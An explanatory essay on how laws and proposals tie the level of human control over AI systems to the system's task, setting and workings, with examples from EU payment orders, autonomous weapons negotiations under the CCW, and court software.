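# How the properties of an AI system determine the human control that law requires

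## How a system's properties can determine the human control it needs

Many laws require a person to keep some control over what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Lawyers and engineers usually call this human control or human oversight. It can be tight, as when a judge decides a case and only consults the software, or loose, as when a supervisor reviews last week's outputs and adjusts a setting. Some laws require the same control for every system they cover. Others tie the control to the system's properties: the task it performs, where people use it and how it works. Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but the idea now appears in rules and proposals for courts, credit scoring, public administration and AI agents.

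### Two decisions and their properties

Suppose a company wants to collect an unpaid invoice of a few hundred euros from a customer in another EU country. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006), the company fills in a standard form with the sum, the reason for the debt and a description of the evidence. The court checks whether the form meets the conditions and whether the claim appears founded. Article 8 allows the court to automate this check, and under recital 16 it should not need a judge. The court then issues an order to pay, which must state that the court has not verified the company's information. The debtor has 30 days to oppose the order. If the debtor opposes it, the case moves to ordinary civil proceedings, unless the company has asked for the case to end if the debtor objects. An unopposed order becomes enforceable.

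Suppose software predicts whether an arrested person will commit another crime before trial, and a court must decide whether to keep that person in jail. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) reserves this decision for the judicial officer in charge. It forbids any decision on pre-trial detention, sentencing, probation or parole "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

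Few people would object to the difference. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Guglielmo Tamburrini call it "intuitively obvious" that an order over a small sum need not have the same level of human control as a decision on personal freedom. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, break the intuition down into three kinds of property:

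- A *what-property* is the task that the system performs, such as checking a form, assessing evidence or selecting a military target.
- A *where-property* is the setting of use. For a robot or a weapon this is a physical environment. For court software it is an area of law, such as small claims or criminal law.
- A *how-property* is the way the system works, so far as this affects whether people can predict, explain or control it.

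A *bridge rule* connects these properties to a level of control, in the form "if the system has these properties, then this level of human control is required". Under the European regulation, if the task is to check an application for a payment order, and the setting is cross-border debt that nobody disputes, then the order needs no judge unless the debtor objects. In Virginia, if software makes a recommendation or prediction in a criminal case, then a human must make the decision. Neither rule contains a how-property, although one could matter. A court could run the payment check with a fixed list of conditions that any clerk could follow by hand, or with a model that was trained on past orders and whose refusals nobody at the court could explain.

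The regulation sets no ceiling on the sum, so a very large invoice can go through the same procedure as a small one. The light human control is therefore justified by the absence of a dispute and by how easily a mistaken order can be stopped before anyone enforces it, whereas nobody can give a wrongly detained person the lost weeks back. The weakness of the payment procedure is that it relies on the debtor to react. If the debtor leaves the letter unopened, a human may never look at the claim, except in a review that the regulation reserves for exceptional cases.

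### In the loop and on the loop

A *human in the loop* must act before any decision takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can intervene.

In practice, people use the term much more loosely than this. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *Metis AI* (2026) applies the phrase to people who review what an AI has already produced, and uses "human-in-the-lead" for people who do the task themselves with AI support. Two lawyers could therefore agree that a system needs a human in the loop but have different arrangements in mind.

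Baum and Laux propose asking whether the process would produce a decision if a given person did nothing. If it would not, the person's involvement is *constitutive*, and Baum and Laux compare the role to a gate. If the process would go ahead anyway, but the person could prevent, change or override the result, the involvement is *corrective*, and the person holds a switch. An influential scale of automation from 2000, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, puts a computer that acts once a human approves right next to a computer that gives the human a limited time for a veto. The two look almost alike on a screen, but if the human does not respond, the computer that needs approval waits and the other one acts.

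On this test, Virginia's judicial officer is a gate. The payment order works more like a switch, although, unusually, the debtor controls it.

A person's causal role in a decision does not show how much thought they give it. Where sign-off is mandatory, a clerk who clicks "approve" on every file is a gate, because the decision needs the click, but the clerk oversees nothing. Baum and Laux use this distinction to compare two provisions of EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", wording that seems to call for a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux read as calling for a working switch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly reads Article 14 as requiring that the human be able to override the system,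 not merely be present.

Baum and Laux conclude that a good switch may protect people better than a nominal gate. This is surely right, but they are comparing a well-run arrangement with a badly run one, which is no reason to prefer switches in general. Switches also have the known defect that a person who only watches must stay alert with little to do. Baum and Laux also warn that moving from a gate to a switch can make effective oversight harder.

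One machine can also combine several arrangements for human control, so whether there is a human in the loop depends on the decision in question. In an example from the same paper, an autonomous car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. A human can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

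### What the control is for

*Meaningful human control* is control that lets a person prevent errors, bear responsibility and be the real author of the decision. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase to the centre of the weapons debate, where many states took it up without agreeing on its content. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, fill it with three jobs, which they also assign to people who control court software:

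- The human catches errors before they do harm ("fail-safe actor").
- The human keeps responsibility attached to someone ("accountability attractor").
- The human keeps a person, and no machine, as the author of decisions about other people's lives, freedom or property ("moral agency enactor").

A person can be answerable for a result without catching any errors in it, as when a judge signs a decision without reading it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that a law that overlooks this may turn the human into a scapegoat.

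The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also set two conditions for meaningful human control. As *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains, the *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not humidity. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have enough technical and moral understanding for its behaviour to be traced back to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When people did not get their food, the system had failed to track the constitutional commitment to food, and nobody could trace the refusal to a person with effective responsibility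 for it.

Both accounts describe a result, but a legislator also needs to know what the human must have to achieve it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A broken stop button removes the power to change the outcome, while monitoring work too dull for any normal person to stay focused undermines control over their own actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that poor design creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm.

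### Opacity, self-learning and automation bias

Two properties of how a system works, opacity and self-learning, recur in the law because they undermine the knowledge a human controller needs. A system is *opaque* if the people who use it or are affected by it cannot understand why it produced a given output. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that even the programmer may be unable to explain the output. A system is *self-learning* if it changes its own decision criteria based on data without a person approving the change.

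A system can be opaque or self-learning without being both, though people often confuse the two properties. A large neural network that its developer trained once and then froze may be opaque, but it no longer learns. A one-line fraud filter that resets its own threshold every night is self-learning but easy to understand. The two properties also cause different problems. Opacity leaves a reviewer with no grounds for disagreeing with a particular output, while a self-learning system that was tested in January may make decisions differently by June.

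*Automation bias* is the human tendency to accept a machine's output even against contrary evidence. Experiments have documented it. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The AI Act names the bias and requires providers to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If they are right, a bridge rule that requires human approval may produce much less control than its wording suggests.

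### Uniform and graded rules

A *uniform rule* requires the same human control whatever the system's properties, while a *graded rule* requires more or less control depending on those properties. Virginia's law applies only to criminal justice, but within that setting it is uniform. It covers "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, which includes both a points table in a spreadsheet and a neural network.

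The main reason for a uniform rule is certainty, which makes the rule easier to enforce. A defence lawyer in Virginia need only ask whether the judicial officer made the decision, and the developer gains nothing by arguing about how the software works. But that question is easy to answer partly because it does not test whether the officer exercised any judgment, which is as hard to establish under a uniform rule as under a graded one. A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, makes this complaint about EU law, which keeps inserting humans "in the loop" at the risk of producing the appearance of oversight without the substance.

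Graded rules can reserve the closest control for the decisions that can do the most damage. They also cost less than requiring close control of every decision, because human attention is expensive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes control in the loop as the strongest and slowest kind, and notes that it decays into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Control on the loop preserves efficiency but depends on vigilance, which also decays. A clerk who must approve 400 payment orders in an eight-hour day has just over a minute for each. If the law required approval for every order, the clerk's employer would pay for that time but get few real checks, and the clerk could not spend it on disputed cases.

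Under a graded approach, somebody has to classify each system, and may do so wrongly or in their own interest. There are also very many possible combinations of task, setting and technique. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge the difficulty. For weapons, they propose a strict default with exceptions that states agree in advance, which recovers some of the certainty of a uniform rule.

Under either kind of rule, the wording of the requirement matters as much as the level of control it sets. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. (In EU law, the *provider* develops a system and places it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it.) Crootof, Kaminski and Price want policymakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".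 A bridge rule that follows this approach would have to specify the person's time, training and authority as well as their place in the process.

### Legal force and numbering

A level of human control can be binding law, guidance or a scholar's proposal. The payment regulation and the Virginia statute bind courts. The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, with its principle of "user control", is guidance. The levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose bind nobody. A defendant cannot invoke such a proposal, even if it is far more precise than any statute. Amoroso and Tamburrini leave open whether a future regulation of court software should be binding.

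The levels also come in two scales with different numbering. The weapons scale runs from 1, where a human selects the target and starts the attack, to 5, where no human is involved after activation. The court scale runs from 0, where a human does the work with the support of a program, to 3, where the program's decision is binding and final. A higher number means less human control on both scales, but the same number can mean very different amounts of control. At weapons level 3 a human must approve the target before the attack, while at court level 3 no human has any say. The court level closest to prior approval is level 1.

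## Autonomous weapons: if-then rules for human control

Under the most widely used definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets after activation without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the Red Cross both use versions of this definition, which covers many weapons already in service. Examples include Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars to destroy. Landmines arguably meet the definition too. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition, which included only systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do that, so rules based on the British definition would not apply to any existing weapon.

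Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the broad definition only as a starting point. It covers both Iron Dome, whose autonomy has drawn no objections in international forums, and Harpy NG, which could strike a radar that the enemy has moved next to a school since the launch. A legislator cannot use the definition to decide which of these weapons needs closer control. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore begin their 2021 framework, which they also extend to courts, with what the human is meant to do, and work out from this how much control each use of a weapon requires.

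### What the human is there to do

The duty to catch errors comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how armies may fight. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day follow these rules better than soldiers do, since a machine feels no fear or anger and its programmers can make it slower to shoot. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that machines make different errors from people. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into taking a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, mistakes that hardly any soldier would make. A weapon could therefore have a better average record than a trained soldier and still cause a disaster that a person at the controls would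 have stopped. Whoever removed that person has arguably failed to take a feasible precaution. This argument depends on machines' errors continuing to differ from human ones, and on the person having enough time and information to notice them.

The need to keep someone answerable arises because, under international criminal law, people can generally be convicted of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a clinic. The commander did not choose the clinic and may argue that nobody could have foreseen the software's mistake. The programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each argue that they played only a small part in the decision, or that testing for every battlefield was impossible. There may therefore be nobody to convict for an attack that would have been a war crime if a soldier had chosen the target.

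The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks commanders can avoid this gap. A conscientious commander deploys the weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make lethal force permissible, and a commander who deploys it anywhere else is responsible for the damage. Johannes Himmelreich, also a philosopher, offers a test for the control this requires. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini use this test to show the limits of Burri's solution. To know that an order would have the same result in all similar situations, the commander must know what situation the weapon will be in. That may be possible for a missile that flies for two minutes to a known bunker, but not for a munition that will fly above a moving front all afternoon. Burri's position is therefore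 strongest for short missions in well-understood places, which are roughly the cases where the framework allows looser control.

Some scholars would close the gap by making states pay for all civilian damage, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation repairs a loss but doesn't declare the act wrong, as a conviction does. The Nuremberg Tribunal held that international law can be enforced only by punishing the individuals who commit crimes against it.

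The third job, keeping a person as the author of the decision, rests on human dignity and is the most open to dispute. Burri sees nothing disrespectful in an algorithm that attacks an enemy combatant, any more than in a lion that hunts its prey. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even in war an attacker must acknowledge the victim as a person, and that when a machine launches the attack "there is no one who decides" whether the victim should die. Better sensors would not remove this objection, because it would apply even to a weapon that never missed. A critic could reply that a gunner who shells a trench does not decide about each soldier in it either. But the gunner at least intends to kill the people in that trench, and when a machine finds its own targets, no one has even that intention. The objection is much weaker for a program that destroys an incoming rocket, because no person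 is the target.

### Properties, levels and the default

The "if" part of a bridge rule for weapons describes the mission (what-properties), the environment (where-properties) and the technology (how-properties). Amoroso and Tamburrini's what-properties include whether the mission is offensive or defensive, whether humans picked the target in advance or the weapon will look for one, and whether the target is a person, a vehicle or building with people inside, or an uninhabited object. The main where-properties are how quickly the environment can change and whether civilians, friendly troops or hostile autonomous machines may appear in it. The how-properties of most concern are those that make a weapon harder to predict, namely loitering, decision-making learned from data, and swarming, in which many weapons coordinate among themselves.

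The "then" part names one of five levels of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted slightly from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks the target while a human supervises and can abort.
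5. A program selects and attacks targets according to the goals of the mission, and no human is involved after activation.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the human is a gate at levels 1 to 3 and a switch at level 4. At level 3 the operator only has to say yes or no, which is easier to do without thinking than comparing possible targets, as level 2 requires.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States can permit looser control only through an international agreement on a specific kind of weapon and use, and only if they agree that the human can still do all three jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest some limits on these exceptions:

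- Level 4 might be acceptable, but only for weapons that do nothing except defend against objects.
- Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that humans chose at the planning stage. The operator then confirms that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful.
- Level 3 might also be acceptable against people, or against vehicles and buildings with people inside, in a fully structured setting without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.
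- Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming count in favour of level 1 or 2.
- Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the targeting decisions are still reliably a human's.

The default puts the burden of proof on the government that wants to field a new kind of autonomous weapon. Its soldiers must choose the targets until it persuades other states that looser control is enough.

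### Four weapons under the rules

Iron Dome is the easiest case because it defends against rockets and shells, which carry no people and arrive so fast that a human who had to approve each interception would often be too late. If states agreed on the exception, an operator could supervise at level 4 and abort when something looked wrong. But the exception depends on the software recognising the object correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its software had classified as a missile, killing both crew members. A rule for weapons that defend only against objects therefore also needs a where-property, such as airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft do not use.

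Harpy NG also attacks objects, but it does so offensively, searching for many hours with a limited ability to tell what is around them. A commander might launch it when the only radar in the area stands in an empty field, and hours later the enemy may have driven that radar into a hospital car park. It picks its targets without human involvement after launch, so it operates at level 5, which the framework rules out. Its loitering counts in favour of level 1 or 2, so someone would have to see and choose the radar shortly before the strike.

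Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun that targets people in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas and can reportedly operate fully autonomously. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the zone as a fully structured setting and would accept level 3, so that a human can check whether the target is wounded or trying to surrender. Level 4 would not be enough, because the gun could fire before anyone had checked. But the zone is not empty. It contains an inhabited South Korean village, and North Korean defectors have crossed it on foot. Civilians may be present on a given night even in a setting marked as free of them, and under this exception a single soldier approving the attack has to notice them.

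The British missile Brimstone is a borderline case. In one of its modes, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn on the map. The missile cannot loiter, so an operator who fires it must already believe that there are valid targets in the box. But the missile still selects which vehicle to hit, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode. They contrast it with a salvo of munitions that a commander fires at a particular line of tanks. Those munitions divide the tanks among themselves, which looks like level 5, but the commander has already chosen every tank, so the attack counts as level 1. A line of tanks and a small box with tanks in it differ in degree, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about where level 1 ends.

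Brimstone's history supports caution. An earlier version had only the autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. So in 2007 the Royal Air Force, which already owned the weapon, urgently requested a modification that would let a human select the target with a laser.

### Why one level does not suit every weapon

The Dutch government has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. This works well enough if the target is a bridge or bunker that planners have located in advance. It does not work for targets that appear during the mission, because nobody can influence the weapon once it is on its way. The state would still owe civilians a duty of care but would have given up the means to fulfil it.

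Proposals at the opposite extreme allow weapons no autonomy at all. They would outlaw Iron Dome, the German base-defence system MANTIS and the American Phalanx, although hardly anyone objects to their use against incoming shells and missiles. If supervision is enough to remove the danger, banning these systems would take protection away from people under fire and achieve little.

Amoroso and Tamburrini have two objections to putting a human on the loop for every weapon. If supervision were enough for offensive weapons too, armies would build faster and faster ones, until supervisors could no longer react in time. Automation bias also gets worse when a person's only role is to override what a machine has already decided. Both objections also apply to defensive systems, so the case for Iron Dome at level 4 rests on how little harm an unnecessary interception normally does, not on the quality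 of the supervision.

Even within one level, the human's work can vary a great deal, as it does with the surgical robots that Amoroso and Tamburrini study alongside weapons. ROBODOC cuts a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, following a plan the surgeon has made from scans. Bone is rigid and the leg is clamped in place, so the surgeon mainly has to watch for a slip or a departure from the plan. STAR, an experimental robot that has stitched pig intestines, works on soft tissue that shifts and changes shape when touched. The plan can become outdated within seconds, so the surgeon has to keep checking it against the tissue. In both cases a surgeon supervises and can stop the robot, so a rule that only required supervision would treat the two operations alike. It would also treat a ship's defensive gun the same way on the open ocean and outside a busy port.

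For this reason the framework adds design and training duties to the five levels. The weapon should give operators information they can understand, including the reasons it proposes a target, and training should teach them where the weapon is likely to fail. Without this information and training, approval at level 3 can amount to no more than pressing a key.

### Too many factors, or a ban under another name

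Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who have written on meaningful human control for the organisation Article 36, warn that it may be difficult to specify in detail what control each use of a weapon needs, because too many features of the context can matter. A rule that takes account of civilians might still miss those who are in a basement or about to return from a market. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not try to list every feature. The default covers whatever the rules omit, so an incomplete list leads to too much human control rather than too little.

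This is a good answer to unforeseen cases, but it does not help with the cases that the rules foresee. Somebody still has to decide whether a stretch of desert is "fully structured", and in wartime that person will usually be an officer who wants to use the weapon. Precise conditions would help, because "sufficiently structured" leaves most of the judgement to the user. An exception for Iron Dome, for example, could name the type of target, the airspace and the operator's minimum warning time.

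Military powers have the opposite worry, that requiring meaningful human control would amount to banning autonomous weapons. Proposals that allow no autonomy would do that. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that negotiable exceptions will reassure governments that want to keep their air defences. But under their default, even Iron Dome could not operate at level 4 until states had agreed on an exception, and if the agreement required unanimity, a single hostile government could block it. A treaty could solve this by listing the accepted defensive systems from the start. The framework would in practice ban Harpy NG and Brimstone's autonomous mode, and Amoroso and Tamburrini give reasons for accepting that.

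### The Red Cross and American alternatives

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed general prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that are unpredictable by design. Other autonomous weapons would be lawful within strict limits, including human supervision with the power to abort. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this as another graded rule, with level 1 or 2 for attacks on people and level 4 for attacks on objects. The two proposals differ most on weapons that nobody has thought of yet. An underwater drone that hunts submarines would be lawful under the ICRC proposal if it stayed within the limits, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to choose each submarine until states agreed otherwise. The ICRC proposal is stricter than theirs on Super aEgis II.

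The Red Cross still supports the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and lose that status once they get off. The restriction limits what the weapon may target to compensate for its limited ability to interpret context, and it is easier to check than a general duty to be careful.

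The American standard is looser. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the version that Amoroso and Tamburrini examined, unsupervised weapons could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Supervised weapons could defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for humans to react to, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. These rules are close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's own scheme. The directive's weakness is that senior officials can authorise departures from it, so what counts as appropriate can change with the government, and other states have no say.

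### The Geneva negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Since 2024, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on elements of a possible instrument, all of which need consensus.

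The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States should place the weapon under a responsible chain of command and be able to deactivate it in time. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out on its own. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

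All three kinds of property therefore appear in the draft, but it does not specify which combination requires which level of control. The term "context-appropriate" implies that the level varies with context, and the draft leaves whoever uses the weapon to decide what that level is. The measures also rely mostly on limits that people set before launch. Harpy NG might comply if its flight were shorter and its search area smaller, although Amoroso and Tamburrini consider such "boxed autonomy" insufficient on its own.

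The next dispute was about how-properties. A July 2026 draft had a paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December text had mentioned by name. The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph because, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, it gave practical form to the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty also asked states to preserve these requirements. She wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control".

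A commander needs a weapon to be predictable, to anticipate before launch where it will strike and what it will hit, while an investigator needs it to be explainable, to find out afterwards why it hit a clinic, for example. Thorough testing can make a weapon fairly predictable even if nobody can explain why it struck a particular target, so a state could reasonably accept a duty to ensure predictability but resist a duty to ensure explainability. Dropping the predictability requirement is much harder to defend, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack will be proportionate.

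Yet American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the document on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. In nearly 15 hours of revisions, they also removed a provision on ethical considerations and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. The review requirement would have come close to weapons level 3. The Post based its account on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks. The account is consistent with Austria's public complaint in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where the Austrian delegate regrets that a few delegations brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were deleted.

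The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the meeting that the text still requires control and human judgement, and that its measures against risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This wording may keep some of the substance of predictability, though it is vaguer about the weapon itself. Russia's delegate said that human control matters but that states should decide its specific forms and methods; under that approach, there would be no international bridge rules.

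The adopted report's definition of the weapons creates a difficulty for any rule based on properties. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow. The combination that makes up the weapon can therefore change between attacks, and it may be impossible to determine in advance. An official classifying the weapon by its properties would first have to establish which machines belong to it. Setting the level of control for each attack, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini's framework, would handle this better than a single classification when the army buys the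 equipment.

Supporters of a treaty decided to build on the weakened text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In October a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

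The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news site Jurist reported that the United States, Russia and other military powers had blocked one under the consensus rule. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons. The 128 parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

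## Software in court decisions: from small claims to liberty

A judge usually has more time than a gun crew to check a program's output, because the judge can adjourn the hearing, and the losing side can often appeal. Amoroso and Tamburrini still want people in court to do the same jobs as people who control weapons: catch errors, keep someone answerable and make the decision themselves. In court, answerability matters when a party sues a judge or a disciplinary body investigates one. They think the requirement that a human make the decision may even amount to a right of access to human justice.

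A bridge rule for courts starts from the judicial activity, the area of law and the way the program works, with machine learning as the main worry among the how-properties. It then assigns one of four levels of control:

- **Level 0:** A human carries out the judicial activity with the support of a program.
- **Level 1:** A program recommends a solution, which a human can accept or reject. The human must justify any departure from the recommendation.
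- **Level 2:** A program issues a binding decision, and a human verifies that it is lawful and correct only if the party concerned asks.
- **Level 3:** A program issues a decision that is both binding and final.

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not write finished rules for courts, but they offer guidance for whoever does:

- Level 0 is unproblematic if automation bias does not affect the judge's thinking, the judge has had training and the program is transparent enough.
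- Routine activities are the best candidates for level 1 or 2. Their example is the admissibility of evidence, which many trial lawyers would not call routine.
- Decisions on fundamental rights, such as personal freedom or family relationships, belong at level 0 or at most level 1.
- Deep learning, and anything else that makes a program less predictable, is a "compelling factor" in favour of level 0.
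- Level 3 is in principle incompatible with meaningful human control. Exceptions are possible for rights that a person may waive, if everyone concerned gives informed consent.

Some courts have already used software for small procedural tasks. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes a video that China's Hangzhou Internet Court released in late 2019, in which a computer-generated avatar asks whether the defendant objects to the nature of the plaintiff's evidence, and the defendant does not. Asking the question is easy to automate, but if the defendant had objected, somebody would have had to rule on the objection.

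### Four cases

Suppose a supplier claims €400 from a customer for an unpaid invoice. The court's program works through a fixed list of checks: whether the claim names both parties, whether the sums add up, and whether the payment date has passed. Level 2 is enough here because the task is routine, the area is small claims, and a clerk could repeat every step by hand. At this level, the program issues the order and a judge looks at it only if the customer objects. The European payment order works much like this, except that an objection sends the whole dispute to ordinary proceedings. Because the supplier may forgive the debt and the customer may pay it without contesting it, they could even agree to level 3 and treat the program's answer as final, but a customer's failure to open the court's letter would not count as agreement.

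In a custody dispute, two separated parents disagree about where their seven-year-old should live. At level 0, a program might organize the documents or find relevant precedents, and the judge would work out the arrangement. At level 1, the program might compare the file with earlier cases and propose weekdays with the mother and weekends with the father. The judge could approve this or explain in writing why another arrangement is better. The guidance permits levels 0 and 1 but excludes level 2, under which a program could order the child to move and the order would stand until a parent asked a judge to review it.

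The same custody case includes routine steps, such as checking that both parents received notice of the hearing. Under the guidance, a program could probably do this at level 2, since the check itself decides nothing about the family. But if the program wrongly records that the father received notice, the judge may decide the case without hearing him. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to consider what depends on a routine step as well as how difficult the step is.

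Pre-trial detention affects personal freedom, so it also belongs at level 0 or at most level 1. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that helps judges decide on pre-trial release. Its developers advertise it as impartial. At level 0 a judge would treat its score as one piece of information among others. At level 1 the program would recommend detention or release, and a judge who disagreed would have to say why. Either level would satisfy Virginia's statute, which only requires a human decision-maker. At level 2 the program's decision to detain someone would stand unless that person asked for a review, and someone who won a review two weeks later might already have lost their job.

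Suppose the court that handles the €400 invoice replaces its checklist with a deep neural network trained on past payment orders. The network spots forged invoices that the checklist missed, but nobody at the court can explain why it refuses a particular claim. The task and the area of law still suggest level 2, but the technique suggests level 0.

### When the properties conflict

Amoroso and Tamburrini give no rule for such conflicts. The phrase "compelling factor" suggests that the technique should usually prevail, but not that it always must. Their scheme for weapons settles doubtful cases with a strict default, but they propose no default for courts.

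One possible rule is to apply the strictest level that any property suggests. This rule is simple and predictable for lawyers, and it errs on the side of human control. The invoice would go to level 0 because of the neural network, and so would almost everything else, since nearly all the AI that courts might now adopt, including every large language model, relies on deep learning. The Italian *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), a set of recommendations on AI in the justice system, note that generative tools are already available to the public and therefore to judges, even if courts don't buy them. Only older kinds of program, such as the fixed checklist, could still operate at level 1 or 2. The graded rule would become uniform for current AI, whether the case concerned a €400 invoice or jail.

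Under level 0, judges could use software but would still have to spend time on thousands of claims that nobody disputes. The definition also does not limit how much "support" a program may give, so a judge who asked a chatbot for a complete judgment and then signed it could call this level 0.

On 22 April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. Although the arbitrator had formally decided the case himself with the support of a program, the court held that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

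A better rule for conflicts would depend on what harm the opacity does in the particular case. The customer knows whether the goods arrived, so they can recognise a mistaken order without understanding the neural network. An objection also stops the order before anyone enforces it. Level 2 might be defensible even with deep learning if the customer actually receives the order, a human reviews every refusal, and court staff regularly check a sample of the orders. A court could also use the network only to read scanned invoices and use the checklist to decide.

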